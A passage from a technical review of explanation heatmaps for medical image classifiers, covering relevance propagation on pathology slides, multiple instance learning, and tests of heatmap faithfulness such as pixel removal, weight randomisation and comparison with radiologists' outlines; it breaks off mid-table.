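The study used occlusion, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients instead of LRP, and compared the maps with voxel-based morphometry, a statistical method that tests at each voxel whether two groups differ in their amount of tissue. As with the meta-analysis, agreement would show that the highlighted regions differ between people with and without a pathology, but not that the network relied on that difference. The classifier's accuracy also limits what we can learn from its maps. In an earlier study that Chattopadhyay and colleagues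 list, a network with heatmaps reached a balanced accuracy of 84% for both Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia but only 62% for Lewy body dementia, where guessing would give 50%. Its maps for Lewy body dementia therefore mostly explain a classifier that has not learned to recognise the disease.

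## Reading heatmaps of tissue slides

Pathologists often diagnose cancer by looking at individual cells. Their slides are thin sections of tissue, usually stained with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. A scanned slide can have billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once, so a program cuts it into small square patches. Experts label the patches in some studies, but in others only the whole slide has a label, such as "contains a tumour", and nobody marks which of its thousands of patches support that label.

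### Relevance on single cells

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) took GoogLeNet, already trained on photographs, and trained it further for each of three tumour types to tell tumour from other tissue. They used labelled patches of 200 × 200 pixels from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data.

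| Tumour type | Patients | Patches | Patches with tumour | F1 score | Cells annotated for the heatmap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 38 | 26,746 | 71.6% | 0.87 | 3,961 |
| Breast cancer | 72 | 2,748 | 84.0% | 0.95 | 1,803 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 39 | 13,165 | 36.5% | 0.90 | 2,722 |

Hägele and colleagues computed the heatmaps with the epsilon rule (ε = 1) in the final layer and the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers. To test the heatmaps, they had a pathologist mark the identifiable cells in five larger tiles per tumour type. They scored each cell by the average positive relevance in a circle about the size of a cancer cell, then used the AUC to measure how well these scores separated cancer cells from healthy cells and other marked structures. A heatmap that highlighted every nucleus equally would have an AUC of 0.5, so this test is stricter than checking whether relevance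 falls on a large region such as the hippocampus.

All three classifiers scored clearly above 0.5. The melanoma classifier did worst because its heatmaps showed weak positive relevance for tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes (immune cells that have moved into the tumour) in two of its five tiles. Without those two tiles, its AUC was 94%, but that figure covers only the easier tiles. The lymphocyte finding is more useful because immune cells and cancer cells often appear together, and a classifier can learn to treat one as a sign of the other while its patch-level accuracy stays high.

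The AUC measures a heatmap's plausibility rather than its faithfulness, because a network may need only a few cancer cells to label a patch, and a faithful map would then leave out the other cancer cells.

The maps also depended on how the researchers balanced the training data. When they raised the share of cancer patches in each training batch from 50% to 80%, the melanoma classifier found 92% of the cancer patches instead of 88%, with slightly more false alarms, and its heatmaps became almost entirely positive.

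### Three biases in the training data

The first bias came from an existing set of 2,116 breast cancer tiles, whose labels described only the cell at the centre. Hägele and colleagues trained a network on these tiles without shifting the images, which strengthened the effect. Relevance was concentrated at the centre of the tiles, and the network sometimes missed cancer cells elsewhere. Ordinary test data could not reveal the problem because the labelled cell was also at the centre of those tiles. Training on random crops of 120 × 120 pixels spread the relevance more evenly and improved the cell-level AUC by 5% on seven annotated tiles, an improvement they describe as a trend.

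They planted the second bias themselves by placing a 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner of every cancer patch. Its colour was close to the stain's, so it was hardly visible in some patches. The classifier reached 100% test accuracy, and its heatmaps concentrated on the square. The remedy is to remove the square, but they do not report how much this helped.

For the third, they left necrosis (dead tissue) out of the melanoma training data. An annotator might do the same, since necrosis does not help to tell tumour from healthy tissue. The resulting network mistook large parts of necrotic areas for cancer, and average relevance was positive in half of the areas examined. A network trained on the complete data correctly told cancer from healthy tissue even where there was necrosis.

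The people reading the maps knew which fault to look for, as in the user study of concept relevance propagation. The automated searches described later are meant to find unexpected faults. The square is the strongest argument for pixel-level maps because it is much smaller than the image area corresponding to one position in GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM usually operates. Hägele and colleagues expect other fine-grained methods to reveal the same biases.

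### Tissue appearance and molecular data

Binder, Bockmayr and colleagues (2021), in *Morphological and molecular breast cancer profiling through explainable machine learning*, applied heatmaps to properties that a pathologist cannot see. Their classifiers detected cancer cells and lymphocytes in breast cancer images and predicted molecular features of the tumour. The literature review *Artificial Intelligence and Medicine* (2022) lists the molecular data as protein levels, gene expression, mutations, changes in the number of gene copies, and DNA methylation (chemical marks that affect gene activity).

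According to Hägele and colleagues, the classifier in the preprint version was a support vector machine rather than a neural network. Its input was a count of "visual words", a vocabulary of small local patterns, in each image. LRP can divide the classifier's score among the counts and then among the places where each pattern occurred. The resulting map is coarser than one from a convolutional network because its resolution is limited by the grid on which the patterns are sampled.

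The 2018 preprint *Towards computational fluorescence microscopy* reports two checks. One repeated the analysis of gene categories with randomly shuffled labels to see which associations could arise by chance. The other used artificial images in which each molecular property corresponded to a geometric shape, and the predicted properties appeared at the matching shapes.

The preprint concludes that the appearance of breast cancer tissue and its molecular properties are closely linked. This does not establish where in a tumour a molecule is, because TCGA measured molecular features in a piece of tissue as a whole. Suppose that tumours with many lymphocytes tend to have high activity of some gene. A classifier could predict the gene's activity from the lymphocytes, and the heatmap would mark the lymphocytes even if the gene was active in the cancer cells instead. Results on the artificial images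 cannot rule this out, because their designers put each property in its corresponding shape.

It is safer to use the maps to decide where to measure next. The preprint proposes using them to target molecular profiling and to complement immunohistochemistry, in which antibodies stain the cells that contain a particular protein. ecancer's *Making the role of AI in medicine explainable* describes the heatmaps as a way for doctors to judge whether a result is plausible. Doctors can make that judgment about a cancer cell, but they can hardly make it about DNA methylation.

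### One label for a whole slide

Multiple instance learning treats a slide as a bag of patches and trains on the label of the bag. Most classifiers of this kind use attention pooling:

1. An encoder, usually a network trained beforehand on many tissue images, turns each patch into a list of features.
2. An attention module gives each patch a weight, using the softmax as in a transformer.
3. The program averages the features of all patches using these weights.
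4. A final layer computes the class score from the average.

Many studies display the attention weights as a heatmap. An invented slide with three patches shows what is wrong with this. The final layer adds feature 1 and subtracts feature 2:

| Patch | Attention weight | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score of the patch alone | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |
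| C | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted averages are 2.4 and 1.9, so the class score is 0.5. An attention map would mark patch A most strongly, although A is the only evidence against the class. The attention weights ranked the patches wrongly in the earlier two-patch example, and here they also don't show whether a patch counts for or against the class.

Attention maps can also mark tumours where there are none. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) reports strong false positive regions in the attention maps of tumour-free lymph node slides. The attention weights must add up to 1 even when no patch contains a tumour. The study also rescaled each slide's weights to run from 0 to 1, so every slide has at least one patch at maximum brightness.

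### Carrying relevance through the pooling step

Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, treat the attention weights as constants, following Ali and colleagues. If feature d of the average has relevance R_d, patch k with weight aₖ and feature value zₖ_d receives

Rₖ_d = (aₖzₖ_d / Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ_d) · R_d.

A patch's relevance is the sum of its shares of the relevance of all features. In the example, feature 1 has a relevance of 2.4, which splits into 0.5, 1.5 and 0.4 across the three patches. Feature 2 has a relevance of −1.9, which splits into −1.5, 0 and −0.4. The totals for the patches are −1, 1.5 and 0. With a linear final layer and no bias, a patch's relevance is its attention weight times the score it would get alone.

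The backward pass can stop at the patch features, because continuing through the encoder would only divide each patch's relevance among its pixels. This saves computation, but the map has one value per patch, so it does not mark single cells.

Hense and colleagues first tested LRP on bags of handwritten digits, where they knew which digits counted for or against the label. In the hardest task, a bag was positive if it contained two consecutive numbers between 0 and 4, so a 3 mattered only if the bag also contained a 2 or a 4. A score of 1 means that a method ranked all supporting digits highest and all contradicting digits lowest. With a transformer, LRP scored 0.81, attention 0.60 and random numbers 0.54. The "Single" method, which runs each patch through the classifier alone and uses the prediction as the explanation, scored 0.77.

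They then used four sets of slides, with about 10,000 patches per slide on average. They removed the patches in order of relevance, starting with the highest, and averaged the prediction over the whole process. Lower values mean that the prediction collapsed sooner. These are the results for a transformer on correctly classified slides:

| | Lymph node metastasis | Lung cancer type | HPV infection | TP53 mutation |
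|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the classifier | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| LRP | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Single | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Attention | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Random order | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

LRP also did best with plain attention pooling, but its lead over Single was sometimes small (0.31 against 0.34 for TP53).

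One head and neck tumour shows why signed relevance is useful. The classifier wrongly called it negative for human papillomavirus (HPV). The LRP map showed evidence for infection at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against infection inside the tumour. A pathologist found many lymphocytes at the border, which are a known but unreliable sign of HPV. The Single method gave every patch a value between 0.95 and 0.97, although the prediction for the whole slide was close to 0.

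### The larger comparison of 2026

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, extended the comparison to 60 combinations of ten data sets, two encoders and three ways of combining patches. They removed patches once with the most relevant first and once with the least relevant first, and measured the gap between the two curves. Among six methods and a random order, Single had the best average rank (1.8), followed by LRP (2.1) and integrated gradients (2.8). Attention, gradient times input and squared gradients had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9, and attention was often no better than random.

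LRP remained the best method for transformers, while Single, which runs the model on each patch alone, was better for attention pooling and for Mamba, an architecture that processes patches as a sequence. The earlier paper had found LRP best in every slide experiment. Several people worked on both papers, so they had little reason to favour Single, which makes its lead more credible. Its lead also fits the arithmetic of attention pooling. There, LRP and Single differ mainly by the attention weight, which the softmax recalculates whenever patches are removed. In a transformer, the patches exchange information before pooling, so a patch run alone loses that context.

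The results for integrated gradients changed more between the two papers. In 2024, with a transformer, it did no better than a random order on three of the four data sets. In 2026 it was among the three best methods. The encoders and the measure had also changed, and neither paper isolates the cause. A ranking from one set of slides is therefore a weak basis for choosing a method for another set.

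In most tasks, Single also cannot distinguish patches that contradict the prediction from patches that are irrelevant to it. In a breast cancer example, LRP divided the tissue outside the main region into a small area of contrary evidence and a large irrelevant area, while Single showed no boundary between the two.

Other researchers change the classifier instead of explaining it afterwards, so their methods cannot explain a classifier that a hospital already uses. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, built an interpretable model that lets users intervene, and reported accuracy comparable to leading methods on two data sets. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, trained a second set of attention weights to mark contrary evidence. These weights stay close to the first set but lead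 to a different prediction. On the task with consecutive digits, this raised the score for attention from 0.62 to 0.85.

As with brain scans, a heatmap of a slide doesn't show whether a region mattered only in combination with another. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how closely a classifier's behaviour matches readable decision rules.

### What a pathologist can check

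A pathologist can enlarge a marked patch and identify its cells, which a radiologist cannot do with a marked voxel. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues did this systematically for HPV-infected tumours. They took the most relevant 10% of patches on each infected slide, used a program to count the cells of each type, and grouped the slides by these counts. In one group, about 44% of the cells were inflammatory cells inside the tumour, a recognised sign of infection. In another, the marked inflammatory cells lay outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV tumours often arise in the tonsil, which is naturally full of lymphocytes, so the classifier may have responded to the organ instead of the infection.

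A third group consisted mainly of cancer cells. Five of its slides had no typical signs of HPV, and some features suggested an uninfected tumour. The classifier may have used a pattern that pathologists do not know, or a shortcut, and the cell counts cannot show which.

Spatial transcriptomics measures gene activity at many points in a tissue section, so it can be used to check heatmaps without relying on a pathologist's judgment. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the total activity of a gene in small regions, then compared the heatmaps with the measurements at each point, which the network had not been given. For the gene FASN, LRP, Single and integrated gradients reached correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 on three of four slides. On the fourth, LRP failed while the other two reached moderate correlations. For ERBB2, correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.64. Attention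 did worse for both genes. The study covered only four breast cancers and two genes, which were chosen partly because a network could predict their activity.

This check is harder to apply to a mutation. If every cancer cell has the same TP53 mutation, a map of the mutation only outlines the tumour and cannot confirm which patches in it matter. A pathologist can describe the marked tissue but has no known visible sign of the mutation to compare it with. The classifier might respond to the mutation's effects or to something that often accompanies it, such as faster growth. LRP's low value of 0.24 for TP53 is evidence that the map reflects the classifier, but that classifier had an AUC of only 0.75, and the test left out the slides it got wrong.

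Lazard and colleagues released candidate descriptions of tissue patterns for 26 molecular classification tasks, which they regard as hypotheses for experts to validate. Most of these tasks have no established visible signs. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts that considered accurate labels, performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only recommended. This ranking is reasonable for a mutation with no established visible signs, because a genetic test can show whether the prediction is right for patients at another hospital, but no comparable test exists yet for the heatmap.

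## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the classifier

Most heatmaps have no reference measurement to compare them with, so researchers test them indirectly. They change the image, the network's weights or the training run, and check whether the heatmap and the class score respond as they should.

### Removing pixels in order of relevance

Perturbation tests, such as the removal tests on tissue slides, record the class score as parts of the image disappear in order of relevance.

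In the three-pixel network, pixel values of 1, 2 and 1 give a class score of 2, and the basic rule assigns the pixels relevances of 3, 2 and −3. Setting any one pixel to zero lowers the score by exactly that pixel's relevance, so removing the third pixel raises the score by 3. Subtracting the relevances of pixels 1 and 2 from the original score would give −3, but setting both pixels to zero gives −1 because hidden unit H1 switches off.

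Removing all three pixels in the basic rule's order gives scores of −1, −1 and 0. The z-plus rule ranks pixel 2 ahead of pixel 1, and its order gives 0, −1 and 0. The basic rule's order lowers the score faster, so the basic rule does better on this test. If the least relevant pixel is removed first, both rules give 5, 2 and 0, even though the basic rule assigns pixel 3 a relevance of −3 and z-plus assigns it zero. The test uses only the pixels' ranking, so a tie doesn't mean that both relevance values are right.

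The result also depends on the fill value, which replaces each removed pixel. Here are the scores when the most relevant pixel goes first:

| Fill value | Order of the basic rule | Order of the z-plus rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, −1, 0 | 0, −1, 0 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 2 | 2, 5, 2 |

With the same classifier and heatmaps, the basic rule scores better when the fill value is 0, and z-plus scores better when it is 1 or 2. On a real scan, the fill value can also add evidence. Fluid appears dark on a T1-weighted brain scan, so blacking out the hippocampus imitates extreme shrinkage and could raise the Alzheimer's score, when removing evidence should lower it.

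Patch size matters for a similar reason. Removing scattered single voxels leaves most of a structure visible and adds speckle that edge filters may respond to. Larger patches avoid this but hide differences between the pixels inside them. In the three-pixel network, a patch made of pixels 1 and 3 has a total relevance of zero, and removing it leaves the score at 2, even though each pixel has a large effect on its own. A test with large patches therefore can't confirm the fine pattern that distinguishes an LRP map from a Grad-CAM map.

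### Retraining and better fill values

A scan with blacked-out regions is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's score may fall for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which addresses this by training a new network on the altered images and measuring its accuracy. If accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks.

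But this measures the accuracy of a different network. Suppose the original classifier used only the left hippocampus, though the right one shows the disease equally well. With the left one removed, the new network can learn from the right one and still be accurate, so a correct heatmap would score badly.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem, which is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Imagine a classifier that reports whether a nodule is in the left or the right lung. A good heatmap marks the nodule, and the test blacks it out. The new network can then infer the side from the position of the black patch and remain fully accurate. Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class C, the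 altered image x′ and the mask M of removed pixels,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third offsets it only if the altered image doesn't fully reveal the mask. If the fill value occurs nowhere else in the image, the mask is plainly visible, so the third term is zero and the second is included in full.

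Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), estimates each missing pixel from its surroundings and adds noise, which makes the mask hard to recognise. They report that this makes the rankings of attribution methods more consistent between removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first. They also found that skipping the retraining changed the results little and cut computation by up to 99%.

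### The breast MRI case study

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much such choices matter on medical images. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant. A transformer trained on 792 of them classified 57% of the 116 test samples correctly, with an AUC of 0.81 for distinguishing malignant samples from the rest. They note that a heatmap can be faithful to a weak classifier, because faithfulness describes how well the heatmap reflects the model, not the disease.

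They compared seven methods that use attention weights, gradients or both. LRP was not among them, so the ranking is no evidence for or against it. The test removed image patches in steps of 5% and averaged the classifier's confidence over all steps, so lower values are better:

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest value in the image | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
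| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. The black and white used to recolour patches were ten standard deviations from the average brightness, outside the range of the test scans. Attention masking instead excludes a patch from the transformer's computation.

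The best method beat a random order by only 0.009 with black patches, but by 0.176 with attention masking. A team that tested only with black patches would have concluded that none of the heatmaps was much use. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changed with the fill value, but the evidence for this is weaker for the two best methods, which differ by at most 0.010 and have overlapping confidence intervals. They recommend attention masking, which isn't available for convolutional networks.

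The study also tested whether each method explains one particular class, by averaging its maps over the three classes to remove most of the class-specific information. Grad-CAM's result under attention masking then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from that of a random order. The last layer's plain attention weights, which are not tied to any class, reached 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from explaining the right class. Some LRP rules produce nearly the same map for every class, so they could be at a disadvantage in such a comparison.

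### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares each new heatmap with the original for the same image. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that stays the same can't explain what the trained network learned.

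When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, the maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation did not. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost at once when it was calculated with the signs of the map values kept. They did not test LRP directly, but its basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases.

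The three-pixel network shows why the signs matter. Swapping the two output weights, so that H1 has −1 and H2 has 2, leaves the score at 2 but changes the basic-rule relevances from 3, 2 and −3 to −3, 2 and 3. A heatmap of absolute values would be the same before and after the swap.

A second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains the network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on these gives the same heatmap as one trained on the true diagnoses, the heatmap can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. On handwritten digits, gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the digit after training on shuffled labels, so an analyst could have mistaken the maps for valid ones.

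### Why z-plus maps can look alike for every class

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) applied the weight test to LRP and found that some rules barely responded to the upper layers. They traced this to a property of matrix multiplication. Under the z-plus rule, each unit passes non-negative fractions of its relevance to the units below. The fractions between two layers form a matrix, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices in sequence.

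Suppose that every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below it and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% and 60%. The relevance starts entirely at the output unit of class A or entirely at that of class B:

| Layers passed | Relevance when explaining A | Relevance when explaining B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
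| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 30% of what it was, because it mixes the same two patterns in increasingly similar proportions. Sixt and colleagues prove that products of non-negative matrices generally converge in this way. Once the product has converged, the upper layers can change only the map's overall strength, not its pattern. The pattern still varies from image to image because the fractions depend on the activations.

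The proof requires that the matrices approach a limit in which any two units share some of the units below them. Distant units in a convolutional layer share none, so the maps converge first within small neighbourhoods and only later across the whole image.

Negative fractions can prevent convergence. If the first unit passed on 150% and −50% of its relevance, and the second −50% and 150%, the difference between the classes would double at every layer. The basic rule avoids convergence for this reason, but its maps are noisier. DeepLIFT also avoids it, because positive and negative relevance can influence each other. The w-squared and bounded rules have only non-negative fractions, so they do converge.

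The theorem doesn't cover the alpha-beta rule with β above zero, so Sixt and colleagues tested that rule. They sent two random sets of relevance values backwards through a network and measured how similar the sets became. With α = 2 and β = 1, the values converged on the photograph classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With α = 5 and β = 4, the setting Eitel, Albrecht and colleagues chose for brain scans, the values converged less on VGG-16 but considerably on ResNet-50. The theorem doesn't cover the gamma rule either, because that rule keeps some negative fractions, but the rule approaches z-plus as γ grows.

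Composites that use the basic rule near the output did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, where the last convolutional layers have only 7 × 7 positions and a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix them all.

Böhle and colleagues used z-plus throughout for their Alzheimer's maps. Sixt and colleagues think the problem may be minor in this case, because local features are enough to predict the disease and a brain that is affected throughout contains little conflicting evidence. Explaining the "healthy" score as well would test this assumption and take one extra backward pass per scan. If both maps had the same pattern, they would show where the lower layers responded but not what favoured one diagnosis over the other.

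### What a randomisation test measures

Several of LRP's developers replied to this criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They agree that a heatmap should depend on the weights but object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change.

Their first objection is that random noise scores best. A common measure of similarity between two heatmaps depends on their covariance, which averages zero for two maps of independent random noise. Such maps would score almost perfectly without explaining anything. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so a method based on them has an advantage.

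Randomising the upper layers also changes the network less than one might expect. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make it relevant. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. According to a theorem in the paper, if one of two equally large groups of activations is at least ten times as strong as the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carried so much of the signal past one randomised layer that the class scores before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. The LRP map hardly changed either, as expected of a map that reflects the classifier.

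Binder and colleagues then compared the methods on 1,000 photographs and three networks with a removal test, in which they replaced the 30 most relevant patches with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, even though guided backpropagation does badly in randomisation tests. They conclude that randomisation tests should be used only to check whether the weights affect the heatmap at all.

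This is a good reason not to require that a heatmap change completely, but it doesn't resolve the problem of similar maps for different classes. When a program explains "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph, the image, weights and activations are all identical, so none of them can justify identical maps. The removal test doesn't rule out this problem either, because in a photograph with one main object, blurring whatever activates the network most will lower the score even if the map ignores the class. Both sets of results are compatible with a heatmap that locates the important regions but doesn't show which class they support.

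The result of a randomisation test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed. In their 2025 analysis of averaged heatmaps, Binder and colleagues argue that the alpha-beta rule responds weakly to randomisation because the possible range of its relevance values doesn't depend on the size of the weights. That explains why rescaling the weights has no effect, but randomising them also changes their pattern. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that such maps represent the input information used in the decision and do not score the inputs. If so, it would be a mistake to read their values as shares of a class score.

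### Retraining the same network

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same scans produce different networks. Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, trained an Alzheimer's classifier ten times on the 969 scans that Böhle and colleagues had used. Balanced accuracy averaged 86.74% and ranged from 83.06% to 90.12%. For each run and each method, they listed the ten brain regions with the most relevance and calculated how much the lists overlapped between runs:

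| Method | Ranked by sum | Ranked by density | Ranked by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| Gradient times input | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |

LRP was the most consistent method by all three measures. The near-perfect agreement for the sum is weak evidence of consistency, because large regions such as the white matter and the cerebellum get the most relevance anyway. Gain is closer to the medical question because it compares patients with healthy people, and by that measure about two of LRP's ten regions changed between runs. Some of the guided backpropagation maps, averaged over correctly classified patients, highlighted the hippocampus and others did not. Eitel and Ritter report similar variation for the other methods.

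They also measured the distance between different runs' average maps for patients, after scaling each map to its own maximum. LRP had the smallest distance, at 2,241, compared with 2,930 for guided backpropagation, 3,102 for gradient times input and 25,553 for occlusion. These figures are hard to compare across methods, because a map with a few bright points is closer to any other map than a map with broad bright areas is.

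A method can give consistent heatmaps without being faithful to the classifier. If a method always returned a picture of the average brain, its maps would agree perfectly across all ten runs. Guided backpropagation came second for consistency although its maps barely depend on the upper layers, and an LRP rule that converges would benefit in the same way. Eitel and Ritter prefer methods that give similar maps in every run, but a faithful method should give different maps for two networks that reach the same accuracy using different features.

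Later work supports the view that the networks themselves differ. *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* (2019) did not use LRP but trained a mask over maps of patients' grey matter to find the smallest change that would stop an Alzheimer's classifier from recognising them. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) explains that the masks simulated the regrowth of lost tissue, and reports that five training runs produced different masks with no change in accuracy. Because the masks come from altering the input, a propagation rule can't have caused the differences between them. The closest later result for LRP comes from Dyrba and colleagues, who found that the correlation between hippocampal relevance and volume varied widely over ten runs.

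A heatmap may not be robust, even for a single network and a single scan. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that deliberate manipulation can change the heatmap almost arbitrarily while hardly changing the prediction.

### Which tests to run first

The tests differ enormously in cost, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest and stop if the heatmap fails badly. This table lists them from cheapest to most expensive:

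| Test | Cost | What a pass justifies | What a failure justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain another class | One more backward pass per image | The map depends on the class | Not reading the map as evidence for one class over another |
| Randomise the weights | One forward and one backward pass per stage | The map depends on those weights, though noise would pass too | Not using the map to study those layers, unless the scores hardly changed either |
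| Remove patches, with several fill values | One forward pass per step and fill value | The map ranks regions better than chance for this network | Rejecting the ranking if it fails with every fill value |
| Train on shuffled labels | At least one training run | The map depends on what the network learned from the labels | Not using the map to study how images relate to diagnoses |
| Repeat the training | About ten training runs | The finding doesn't depend on one run | Reporting the finding as a property of one network |
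| ROAR | One training run per method and removal level | The removed pixels held information that the rest lacked | Little, because the remaining pixels may hold the same information or the mask may reveal the class |

With 20 steps and three fill values, the removal test requires 60 forward passes per heatmap, which is feasible for a whole test set. ROAR with four methods and five removal levels requires 20 training runs, even without repeats.

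A removal test should compare the heatmap with a random order and a simple baseline, such as ranking pixels by brightness, because a map that only copies salient parts of the image can also beat chance. Even a clear pass is evidence only about the classifier. For example, removing a suppressor, a pixel the classifier uses to cancel noise in other pixels, can change the score even though that pixel alone contains no information about the disease.

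## Testing whether a heatmap marks diagnostic information

To test whether the regions a heatmap marks contain information about the disease, researchers need a reference that does not come from the classifier. They have used either experts' outlines of visible findings or artificial images in which they placed the informative pixels themselves.

### Experts' outlines on chest X-rays

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven attribution methods, including LRP, with two radiologists' outlines of ten findings. A separate group outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the two radiologists served as the human benchmark.

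The study used two measures of how well a heatmap matches a reference outline. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the two outlines share by the total area they cover. If a heatmap marks 20 pixels, all inside a lesion of 100 pixels, the IoU is 0.2. If it marks 1,000 pixels that include the whole lesion, the IoU is 0.1. The hit rate is less strict. It is the share of heatmaps whose most relevant pixel lies inside the reference outline. In one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the IoU was only 0.078, but the most relevant pixel lay inside the outline.

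Of the seven methods tested, including LRP, Grad-CAM generally came closest to the reference, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, Grad-CAM's IoU was on average 26.6% below the human benchmark and its hit rate 29.4% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate. For consolidation, in which fluid or cells fill the air spaces of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% above the benchmark. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or occurred several times in one image.

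Grad-CAM's lead over LRP is weak evidence about which method is more faithful. Grad-CAM's broad patches can fill an outline, while an LRP map made of fine points leaves most of it empty even if every point lies inside. The study also tested LRP on only one of its three network architectures.

### When the map and the outline disagree

A heatmap may match an expert's outline poorly because it misrepresents the classifier, or because it correctly shows that the classifier used something other than what the expert outlined. The classifier of Saporta and colleagues recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's IoU for them was 0.163. A network can recognise a pacemaker from a short piece of wire, and a correct heatmap would then leave most of the device unmarked. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which cause was responsible.

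One of their results suggests that a heatmap's IoU depends partly on the classifier. When they replaced the group of 30 networks with the best single network, Grad-CAM's IoU fell for all ten findings. Combining 30 networks may also smooth the map, so the fall may not be due only to worse reasoning.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tried to separate the two causes. They studied six models that answer written questions about an image, and kept a question only if it passed three checks:

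1. The model correctly answers whether the X-ray shows a particular finding.
2. An image-editing program removes the finding from the region that experts marked, and the model changes its answer.
3. The program edits the rest of the image instead, and the model keeps its answer.

For questions that pass these checks, the marked region is a fair reference because changing it changes the model's answer. Only 2.3% of questions passed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, and 4.9% for a version with further medical training. The remaining questions include wrong answers and may include failed edits, so the low figures do not mean that the models ignored the experts' regions in all of them. But they do show that a study can rarely assume that an expert's box marks the evidence a model used.

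The table gives results in per cent for four of the eleven methods on two of the three data sets. Precision is the share of the marked area that lies inside the expert's box, and recall is the share of the box that the method marked.

| Method | IoU, ImaGenome | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
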